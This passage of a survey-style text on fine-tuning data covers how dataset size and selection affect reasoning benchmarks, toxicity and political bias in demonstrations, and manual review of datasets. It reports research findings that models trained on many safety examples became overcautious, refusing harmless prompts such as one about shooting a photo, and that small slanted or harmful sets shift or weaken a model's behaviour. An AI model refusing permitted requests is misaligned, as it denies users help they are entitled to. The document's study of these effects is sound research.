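The content of the examples mattered a great deal. With about 500 problems in each set, training on the best-rated solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst-rated ones. In a separate test, the model scored 51.5% after training on 500 past AIME problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, about 16 points more than after training on 500 easy problems. Past AIME problems closely resemble the test, so part of that advantage may come from practising the right kind of problem.

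### The case from larger sets

Guha and colleagues worked with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data. They released four generations of models along the way:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
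| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The scores rose with each larger set, but other things changed as well. The last step added only a fifth more data and raised the 2025 AIME score by almost 15 points, so better questions and a different teacher must account for much of the gain. Scale alone wasn't enough either, since another dataset with 1.4 million examples brought the same starting model to an average of 42.1 on twelve tests, compared with 55.3 for OpenThoughts3.

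Guha and colleagues also compared OpenThoughts3 with LIMO and s1.1 by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on OpenThoughts3 did better in mathematics, coding and science. The dataset is so large partly because the teacher answered each question up to 16 times, and training on several answers per question improved the scores. Questions from the best one or two sources gave better results than a mixture of eight or sixteen. This is somewhat at odds with LIMA's emphasis on variety, although a single good source can still contain many kinds of problem.

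### Small selected sets in 2026

Researchers have since tried to get the benefits of a large pool without paying to generate it. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, choose problems by looking only at the beginning of each reasoning trace:

1. The teacher writes the first 100 tokens, where it usually restates the problem.
2. The software alters the student's weights slightly and measures the student's loss on those tokens. A high loss here indicates a hard problem, and the method discards the easier group.
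3. The teacher extends the remaining traces to 1,000 tokens. The software measures the loss under several different alterations and groups problems with similar results, which are likely to teach similar things.
4. It draws equal numbers from these groups, and the teacher writes full traces for the chosen problems only.

With 5,000 examples, this method matched a model trained on the 89,000 mathematics examples in OpenThoughts-114k. With 7,500, it did 2.5% better. But some of the advantage may come from the teacher. Jin and colleagues used QwQ-32B, which Guha and colleagues had found to be a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the older set. The comparison model was also an early one that scored less than half as high as OpenThinker3-7B on AIME 2024.

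Their other experiments are stronger evidence that small sets can work nearly as well as larger ones. On physics olympiad problems, the model averaged 3.58 points before fine-tuning, 9.14 after 1,000 examples and 9.76 after 5,000. The last score varied by 0.74 either way, so the extra 4,000 examples had no clear effect. In medicine, 1,000 selected examples came within 0.6 points of the full 23,000 and closed 76% of the gap between a random thousand and the full set, so even the random thousand was only about 2.5 points behind.

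The claim that even fewer examples are enough is less convincing. Bsharat and Shen (2025), in *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation*, report that 90 examples can beat a thousand. They gave a teacher model ten versions of each of 90 problems, some with added encouragement such as a promised tip of $200,000, so the training set had 900 examples.

The problems came from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2024. These have 30 problems a year, so the 90 must include every problem on the AIME 2024 test that the researchers then used to evaluate their models, and gains on that test mean little. On AIME 2025, which doesn't overlap with the training set, the 32-billion-parameter model beat s1.1 by 3.33 points, or one problem.

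### The defenders' reply

Advocates of the hypothesis can accept that accuracy keeps rising and still maintain that the ability comes from pretraining. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues read the hypothesis as a claim that scores stop rising quickly. They propose to measure the amount of *information* a model needs instead. The complexity of a task T at a required score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

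C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the complexity becomes C(T_δ | θ). A program that solves school mathematics from scratch would be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. A much shorter program may be enough if it can use a pretrained model. The restated hypothesis is that pretrained models make many complex tasks simple in this sense.

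The program can contain a prompt, a small set of added weights or a compressed training set, so the definition allows these methods to be compared on the same scale. Storing a token takes about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a dataset's compressed size is its total loss converted into bits. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens had an average loss of 1.5, for example, they would compress to about 200 kilobytes. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, about 70,000 times as much.

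Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some of these tasks. This supports the first step of the argument, because a program that small can't contain the ability itself.

It is much weaker support for small training sets, because the measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A developer might need a million examples to find a good 151-kilobyte adjustment. The researchers also found that getting the best performance from models fresh out of pretraining typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the usual further training, the same performance took a program several orders of magnitude shorter. The later stages therefore made the abilities much easier to reach, even if they created few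 of them. The new definition also sets no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

The evidence is mixed on whether SFT teaches models new abilities. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests that the model mostly learned a way of working. But they also cite studies in which SFT increased the range of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

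### Where the conclusion holds

A thousand varied examples can teach a base model to respond like an assistant, and a few dozen can add a missing format. A thousand examples can also bring out much of a model's existing skill in mathematics. After training on 1,000 examples, s1 scored 23 points higher on AIME than the model it started from. DeepSeek's distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 46 points higher than that same starting model.

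The remaining half matters to anyone who wants the best possible model, and other skills seem to need far more data. For example, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on up to 100,000 records of agents at work. The model scored 24.3% on a test of repairing real software with 10,000 examples, 26.3% with 31,600 and 39.7% with 100,000, with no sign of levelling off. A small set is also unsuitable for teaching a model a large body of facts it has never seen.

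A small set of demonstrations brings out less ability in a model that learned less before fine-tuning. LIMO's examples barely improved the older Qwen model. Training on Bespoke's 17,000 traces did not improve the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on AIME 2024, but it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score far above its starting point, to 63.3.

Small datasets look better when a judge compares the style of open-ended answers than when a program checks whether the answers are right.

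## Toxicity and bias in demonstration data

A small set of demonstrations can change the format of a model's responses and how it handles insults, dangerous requests and political questions. Developers who check for this look for toxicity and bias. Toxicity is abusive, hateful, sexual or violent content, or encouragement of harm, judged in context. A reader can usually judge it from one example if they see the prompt and completion together. Bias is a systematic skew in how a dataset treats groups, opinions, languages or kinds of request, and finding it mostly requires comparing many examples.

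Toxicity and bias can overlap. A completion that insults women is toxic and also expresses a prejudice, even if it is the only such completion in the dataset.

### Hard cases

Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but stopped because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text. For example, an insult that may hurt a chatbot user could be useful for training software to detect abuse. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether a response denigrates a protected group or contains violent content.

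Suppose a prompt asks why one ethnic group is inferior, and the completion declines and explains what is wrong with the premise. This is a good demonstration because only the prompt is toxic. If the trainer masks the prompt, the model isn't trained to write the hateful request. A filter that searches the whole example for hateful language would delete this example, and the model would lose a chance to learn how to respond.

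In another example, a student asks what a segregationist newspaper printed in the 1950s, and the completion quotes a sentence containing a slur and explains its purpose. Because the slur is in the completion, training makes it more probable after similar prompts. The answer still isn't toxic, because it reports the slur without using it against anyone. A developer might prefer, as a matter of style, answers that describe the slur without printing it.

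Dialect causes the opposite problem, in which software rates harmless text as toxic. Perspective, a widely used scoring tool, estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) cites research showing that such tools are more likely to flag African American English and wrongly flag words that merely name a group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 harmless examples are in African American English, and a filter wrongly removes 20% of these and 5% of the rest. The dialect's share of the set falls from 5.0% to 4.2%, so the filter has added bias without removing any toxicity.

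A set can also be biased without containing an offensive sentence. For example, if a set has 200 questions about taxation, each with a polite and accurate completion that argues for lower taxes, it teaches the model to take one side, even though any one of the completions would be a fair response to a user who asked for that argument. The skew can be harder to notice if the set also includes requests for the opposite argument but their completions are short, reluctant or full of warnings.

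### Eighty answers about sensitive subjects

Solaiman and Dennison, who did their work at OpenAI, tried to change GPT-3's behaviour on sensitive subjects with a very small set of demonstrations. They built it as follows:

1. They chose eight categories, including health, relationships and terrorism.
2. They wrote down the position the model should take in each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.
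3. They wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten covered categories where the model had done badly.
4. A professional writer answered the questions in 40 to 340 words each, using the researchers' outlines for the ten sensitive ones.
5. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on the answers for two epochs.

In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers wrote the completions herself. The resulting model's answers were worse and seemed more biased, so the team hired a writer.

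For the test, three people rated answers to 40 new questions from 1 to 5 according to how well they matched the chosen positions. They didn't know which model had written each answer. These are the average ratings for seven of the eight categories:

| Category | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
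| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Toxicity scores from Perspective also fell, and both measures improved most in the largest models. Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set, so the models had learned more than a few specific answers. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier score.

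Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to test whether any well-written text would have the same effect. The toxicity scores of these models fell between those of the other two groups. This control is useful but imperfect because the passages weren't answers to questions. Part of the remaining difference may come from practice at giving careful answers, whatever values those answers express. The researchers mention a more revealing control, a dataset that expresses the opposite values.

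Fine-tuning removed some prejudices and introduced others. The largest model's most common descriptive word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, to "Heterosexual". Some smaller fine-tuned models still produced "Terrorism". When asked why prisons hold so many Black and Brown people, a fine-tuned model gave a calm answer about poverty and the legacy of slavery but left out racism in the justice system. The researchers judged the answer misleading. Such an omission would be hard to catch with a toxicity score.

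### How many refusals are enough

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations had a toxic or malicious prompt. For these, Zhou and colleagues wrote completions that refused all or part of the request and explained why. They then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It refused to give a celebrity's address but was more likely to help when the user only implied a harmful purpose.

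The LIMA paper does not compare the model with a version trained without the 13 examples, so their contribution is uncertain. Some of the good behaviour may come from the general tone of the other 987.

In a larger experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples, varying the number added from 100 to 2,000. They took the safety prompts from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the completions, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them.

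Without added safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. Helpfulness hardly changed, and win rates against text-davinci-003 stayed between 30% and 34%. The automatic judges weren't fully independent, since one came from OpenAI, whose model had also written the completions in the safety examples. But the researchers also compared responses by hand, without knowing which model had produced them, and reached similar conclusions.

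Adding more safety examples eventually made the model too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested it on 50 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to "shoot a photo". After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious in more than half of its responses. These examples made up only 9% of the training set, so the overall share of refusals would not have looked alarming. The problem was more likely that nearly every prompt about killing or shooting came with a refusal, which taught the model to react to the words. Including ordinary answers to questions about killing weeds or shooting photographs might prevent this, but the experiment didn't test it.

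Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") were more likely to obey harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") than models trained to refuse instructions. Even models trained without safety examples usually rejected a hateful claim when asked whether they agreed with it, but wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. A developer who tests only a model's stated opinions could therefore overestimate its safety.

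Small sets of harmful examples can also weaken a model's safe behaviour.

### InstructGPT's mixed results

Demonstrations were only the first stage of InstructGPT's training, so its results don't isolate their effect. When told to be respectful, the finished model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions.

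Ouyang and colleagues also tested a model that had gone through SFT but no RL. The table compares the largest version of each model. The toxicity rows show average Perspective scores, where lower is better. The other two rows show scores from bias tests, where higher is better and the maximum is 1.

| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
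| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Winogender, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |

By these averages, demonstrations alone produced nearly all of the reduction in toxicity under the respectful instruction. The SFT model became more toxic when told to be offensive, but its toxicity score was still lower than GPT-3's. However, labellers liked its continuations least and rated them worst at following from the opening text. Some of the low toxicity may just be due to very short or broken responses.

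The bias tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. In Winogender, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. CrowS-Pairs includes a pair in which the hard-working man is named Carl or Jerome. The score is the entropy of the model's choice,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of probability it gives to the first sentence. With no preference, p is 0.5 and H is 1. If the model favours one sentence by 80% to 20%, H is 0.72, and at 90% to 10% it is 0.47.

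InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on either test, and the SFT model looks considerably more biased. But entropy measures only how strong a preference is, so a model that always chose female mechanics would score the same as one that always chose male mechanics. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT showed stronger preferences than GPT-3 on both tests. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in this bias and suggest that models given such an instruction are more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices are stereotyped.

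### Where the skew comes from

Bias can come from the people who write and judge the examples. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey, about three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this group doesn't represent everyone who will use or be affected by the model. They also paid only one labeller to judge most comparisons, which hides any disagreement between labellers.

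Background can affect what people find offensive. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a message that calls its reader "bro", which might offend an elderly woman but not a teenage boy. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a study of models that predict individual judgements, found no relevant association between those judgements and the annotators' backgrounds, and cites earlier work with the same result. A varied team is a sensible precaution, but age and nationality alone may predict little about how someone will label a text.

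Labellers also follow other people's rules. In their survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that project managers and clients often decide which values the labels should reflect. At OpenAI, the researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases. Such rules can reduce bias as well as add it. In InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines, for example, OpenAI reminded labellers not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the American one.

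Demonstration data also skews toward the users who supply the prompts. OpenAI chose its early customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the first users came disproportionately from those employees' networks.

The language of demonstration data limits who benefits from it and whose norms it expresses. InstructGPT's data was almost all in English, and Solaiman and Dennison worked only in American English and based several of their positions on American law. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of conflicting values in GPT-3, supports small targeted datasets like theirs but emphasizes the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators involved. Translating an American answer about family duties into Swahili would not add another point of view to the data.

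When a model writes the completions instead of human labellers, the model fine-tuned on them can pick up the first model's tendencies. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on public logs of ChatGPT conversations inherit some of ChatGPT's safety behaviour. One such model refuses to explain how to kill someone, although its developers made no special effort to train it to refuse. Excessive caution and political opinions could spread in the same way.

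### Political slant in the data and the model

Researchers have recently measured political bias more closely than any other kind. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data for four stages of Olmo 3's training. They left out the later RL stage, whose data is mainly mathematics and code. Two other language models classified each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties.

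| Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining on filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The SFT set contains less political material than the pretraining data, but that material is much more one-sided. The classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so it may have understated the difference. GPT-4.1, the teacher, may be one cause because it rewrote many of Olmo 3's older completions, but the users' prompts may have contributed.

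Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the model's answers. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, on subjects such as free childcare, and collected 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and sampling repeatedly. For each of eight policy issues, they measured how consistently the model took one side and how far the training documents favoured that side. Across the issues, the correlation between these two measures was 0.96 for the SFT data and the SFT model.

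This doesn't show that the demonstrations caused the slant. The correlation between the base model and its pretraining data was already about 0.91, and every dataset favoured the same side of each issue. An SFT model with the same slant as the base model would therefore also match the SFT data closely. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views on US Supreme Court cases and its instruction data. But only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in that data, so the test could easily have missed a correlation.

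Researchers who compare base models with their finished versions disagree about how much political leaning changes after pretraining. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a significant leftward shift in three families of open models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that later training introduces or greatly strengthens a partisan pattern. But *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found moderate or small effects on most questions, and on a few, such as stay-at-home parenting, the effect went in the opposite direction.

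Some of this disagreement may arise because base models are hard to question. Their answers are inconsistent, and "yes" and "no" are often not among their ten most probable next words. A weak preference can look stronger once the model learns to answer the question. These comparisons also include the effects of all training after pretraining, not just SFT.

Experiments that change only the fine-tuning data give clearer evidence of its effect. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on deliberately slanted answers. A set of 100 examples was enough to shift the ideological slant of a model's answers, including on topics the set didn't cover. The shift still occurred when slanted examples made up only 2% of the training data. GPT-3.5, the more capable model, shifted more than Llama-2-7B.

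Political slants in apparently harmless data can also spread to other topics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on left-leaning or right-leaning versions of such material about economics. When asked what it thought about Black people, one right-leaning model attributed remaining inequalities mainly to skills and preferences, not discrimination. A left-leaning model argued that major redistribution usually requires violence or the threat of it, though this is weaker evidence because the prompt had asked for the best case for violent revolution. However, the researchers also measured broader shifts and saw the effect with data about musical taste.

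Not every change in a model's political answers after fine-tuning reflects a hidden ideology. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to like teams from either the American South or the coasts also gave different political answers, but the changes had no clear partisan direction. The original model usually denied having opinions, while the training data contained only opinions. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to express opinions in general.

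The tests are also unstable. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. The test gives a model an economic and a social score based on how strongly it agrees with 62 statements. Neutral data significantly changed 26 of 32 scores, and political data significantly changed 24 of 32. Political text need not favour one side, so this result doesn't contradict the experiments with slanted answers. But it means a changed score is poor evidence of slanted data unless the researchers also fine-tuned a model on neutral data and saw a smaller change.

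### What an unbiased dataset would be

Even with better measurements, developers would still have to decide what to aim for. One natural aim is to give each side equal weight, which can mean different things. Suppose 100 demonstrations answer the question "Should 16-year-olds be allowed to vote?" If 50 argue for it and 50 against, the set is balanced, but a model that imitates it would give each user only one side, more or less at random. Users would all get both sides if each of the 100 demonstrations presented both.

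Even-handedness can also mean helping people equally well whichever side they ask for. Anthropic's paired-prompts method tests this by making matching requests from opposing political perspectives and comparing the responses. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this idea to SFT using 3,240 new pairs of prompts. Each training prompt includes a label for the editorial perspective of its completion. The hypothesis is that, after training, adding the label "UNBIASED" to a prompt will produce a more even-handed response than ordinary SFT would.

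Ceron and colleagues reject giving every opinion the same opportunity as a general remedy for bias, because it could mean including defences of Nazism. They also consider true political neutrality impossible. They would rather have developers document what their data contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its sources and decide whether to use the model. This makes bias easier to investigate, but labellers still need guidance on what to write.

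Another proposal is for the data to reflect the views of the people the model serves, which would limit the developer's power to impose its own opinions. But the labellers, paying customers, end users and people affected by a model's answers are different groups, and a majority in any of them can outweigh a minority. Ouyang and colleagues argue that no model can match everyone's preferences. They suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. They also consider separate models for groups with different values, but recognise that each model could still affect people outside its group.

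Solaiman and Dennison instead chose their values and wrote them down. They argue that "lack of a position is still a position". They wanted their model to be nonpartisan except where human rights or the law were at stake, and to oppose discrimination. Critics can at least see and challenge written positions. They accept that their positions reflect an American perspective and that no single organisation should decide what is appropriate everywhere. Writing a separate set of values for each culture would be difficult, and whoever spoke for a culture might overlook its minorities. Ziems and colleagues therefore want developers to involve affected people at every stage, and warn that doing nothing favours existing arrangements.

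These aims suit different questions. Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question, and equal numbers of completions on each side would teach the model something false. What the voting age should be depends partly on values, so a completion that presents both cases is usually better. A request for a speech in favour of one side should get a good speech, and the dataset should contain equally good speeches for the other side. Many disputes mix facts and values, and people who disagree about the answer often also disagree about whether the question is one of fact or of values.

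## Manual review of the data

After developers decide what counts as a toxic or one-sided answer, they need to check whether their dataset contains any. The most direct way is manual review, in which people read all the examples or a sample and correct or remove the faulty ones. OpenAI recommends this kind of check when a fine-tuned model has problems with grammar, logic or style.

The argument for reading the data before training rests on four claims:

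1. Models imitate the faults in their demonstrations.
2. Automatic filters miss some of these faults.
3. Human readers recognise them.
4. People can read enough of the data at an acceptable cost.

### Faults that get through

There is good evidence that models copy faults in their training data. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) found clear errors in three instruction datasets, including Alpaca, and some of these errors reappeared in models trained on the data. But reasoning traces with wrong final answers can still be useful, as described earlier, so reviewers should spend more of their time on short factual answers.

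Simple keyword filters also miss a lot of toxic text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to classify three million web pages from three collections. The model rated 4.1% of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, which is unfiltered, compared with 3.9% in FineWeb and 2.1% in C4, which had both been filtered for hateful and sexual keywords. These are pretraining collections and a model made the judgements, but a keyword filter has the same weakness with demonstrations, where it can't recognise a polite answer that tells someone to stop taking their insulin.

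### What audits have found

Several researchers have measured error rates by reading samples. Wang and colleagues checked 200 Self-Instruct examples, as described earlier. *SALUS* (2026) reports a check of BIRD, a benchmark of questions paired with database queries. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) covers model-generated Japanese instructions. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a model checked synthetic training answers against outside sources.

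*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports the largest manual review in this section. The researchers studied Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, for which crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of two. They read the replies that the workers had preferred.

| Data | Examples checked | Faulty | 95% interval |
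|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 200 | 46% had at least one invalid part | 39–53% |
| BIRD | 200 | 34% were wrong | 28–41% |
| Anthropic's "harmless" replies | About 4,200 | 43.7% were harmful | 42–45% |
| Japanese instructions | 100 | 6% broke the required format | 3–12% |
| Synthetic advice | 40 | 27.5% had a clear factual error | 16–43% |

The rates can't be compared directly because the reviewers used different standards. The Japanese reviewers did not require exact facts, because the data was meant to teach a model to follow instructions. Their 6% rate might have been much higher under the Self-Instruct standard.

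The label "harmless" was often misleading in the Anthropic data. Only 11.8% of the preferred replies were what the label suggests, a refusal or a helpful explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for instance by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternatives were worse. Such replies are good enough for comparisons, but developers also use preferred replies as demonstrations, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in the first stage of their training experiments.

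A published clean-up can also be uneven. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of the same dataset. The clean-up removed 903 of 2,307 records (39%) as toxic from one harmlessness subset, but only 634 of 76,256 (0.8%) from the training set. Harmlessness conversations make up about 27% of the original dataset. If they made up a similar share of the training set, removing 39% of them would have cut the training set by about 10%.

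### What readers miss

The claim that people recognise faults is the weakest of the four. In BIRD, 68 of the 200 sampled tasks were wrong. After a manual review, BIRD's team published an update that left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used only expert readers, who still missed important details and changed their minds when they discussed the examples. The faults included answers that look fine to someone who skims the prompt, such as a three-letter abbreviation when the prompt asked for two letters, or a program for calculating an average when it asked for the average itself.

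Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a fault. For *\llinstruct* (2024), a project on English tests, ten experts worked in pairs, and each pair judged 50 examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.93 on the type of instruction, 0.78 on whether the output was correct and 0.49 on whether the example was valid. Most disagreements about validity were over whether a usable example still needed editing.

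Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of examples on which two readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people read the same 200 examples. Each flags 20, and ten of these are the same. They agree on 180 examples, or 90%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flag a random tenth of the data would agree 82% of the time, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

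The overlap also gives an estimate of how many faults both readers missed. Each reader found half of the faults that the other found. If every flag is right and the readers make mistakes independently, each found about half of all the faults. Each found 20, so the total is about 40. Together they found 30, which leaves about ten that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because subtle faults are hard for both readers to spot.

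### How much people would have to read

A random sample is good at measuring common faults and bad at finding rare ones. If k of N examples are faulty and a reviewer reads n at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty example is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Suppose 13 of 13,000 demonstrations are toxic, and reading one takes two minutes.

| Examples read | Chance of drawing at least one toxic example | Toxic examples drawn on average | Time |
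|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 0.2 | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 65% | 1 | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 97% | 3 | 100 hours |
| 13,000 | 100% | 13 | 433 hours |

Even after reading 3,000 examples, the reviewer would probably have found only three of the 13. The reviewer would know that there is a problem, but the other ten would still be in the data.

Finding no faults in a random sample puts an upper limit on the fault rate of the whole dataset. If 1% of a large dataset were faulty, 300 random examples would all be clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). A reviewer who finds no faults in 300 examples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In a dataset of 13,000, that still allows up to about 130 faulty examples. The limit assumes that the reviewer notices every fault, and it rises to about 1.4% if they notice only 70% of them.

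Whether people can review a whole dataset depends on how many examples it has and how long they are. At two minutes per example, one person could read a LIMA-sized set of 1,000 in a week and 13,000 in about 11 weeks. A million would take 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work, and a second reader would double the hours. Two minutes is optimistic for current data. The agent records described earlier average 45,000 tokens, perhaps 34,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one record takes more than two hours to read, and all 100,000 would take about 225,000 hours.

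### A workable procedure

For most datasets, then, people can read only part of the data. The following steps make that reading count for more.

Reviewers should work from written criteria that cover correctness, fit to the prompt and toxicity separately, with borderline examples for each. They should see the prompt and completion together.

**Two people should read the same trial sample independently.** If they agree poorly, the criteria need work before the main review starts. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the human values expressed in 6,501 of Anthropic's preference records, after several rounds of discussion and practice. Its five readers reached 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure that corrects for chance. They settled the remaining differences by discussing them, refining the criteria or asking a third reader. High agreement shows that people apply the criteria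 in the same way, though they could all be overlooking the same thing.

**A manual review should use separate random and targeted samples.** Reviewers use the random sample to estimate how common faults are, and the targeted sample to find faults where they are likely, such as in examples that a filter flagged, examples on sensitive subjects, or data from a new supplier. Targeted sampling also helps reviewers detect bias, because they can collect every prompt about a subject such as taxation and compare the answers side by side.

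*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged the 5.3% of Anthropic's preference records that fitted worst with similar records. A model judge found 32.4% of the flagged records faulty, compared with 14.9% of a random sample. A reviewer would therefore find faults about twice as fast by checking flagged records as by checking random ones. But if 14.9% is the rate for the whole dataset, the flagged records contain only about 12% of all the faults.

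**Reviewers should correct the examples worth correcting and remove the rest.** Pęzik and colleagues adapted several thousand examples from open datasets for their Polish corpus. Many were simplistic or wrong, but became useful once annotators had corrected them. Removing examples is quicker, but it can skew the dataset if most of the faults are in one subject or language. When the same fault keeps appearing, developers should fix its source, such as a template, an instruction to labellers or the teacher model.

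Reviewers should record every change, including the original text, the new text and the reason. Weber-Genzel and colleagues could study errors in Super-NaturalInstructions because its makers had kept the old versions. In 455 of 1,613 tasks, outputs differed from those before the final round of peer review. In 17 of those tasks, three experts all agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error.

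After making corrections, the developers should draw a new random sample. Reusing the first one would only show that they had fixed the faults they already knew about.

### Classifiers and model judges as reviewers

Software can screen the whole dataset first, so that a person reads only the examples it flags. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic examples and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In the set with 13 toxic examples out of 13,000, it would flag about 12 toxic examples and 260 harmless ones. A person could read all 272 in nine hours, instead of the 433 hours needed for the full set, and would miss only one or two toxic examples if they judged every flagged example correctly.

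Deleting everything the classifier flags would be a worse use of it, because about 96% of the deleted examples would be harmless. Many could be good refusals or dialect text that such filters wrongly flag.

Real filters remove some harmless examples and keep some harmful ones. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model that was asked whether each example would be harmful to train on and a detector based on a model's internal activity. With both filters, losing harmless examples lowered accuracy on the task, and keeping harmful ones left the trained model more harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that model judges overestimate the harm in vague agreement, such as a reply that promises to help with a crime but gives no useful details. Fine-tuning a judge on just 300 examples reduced this problem considerably.

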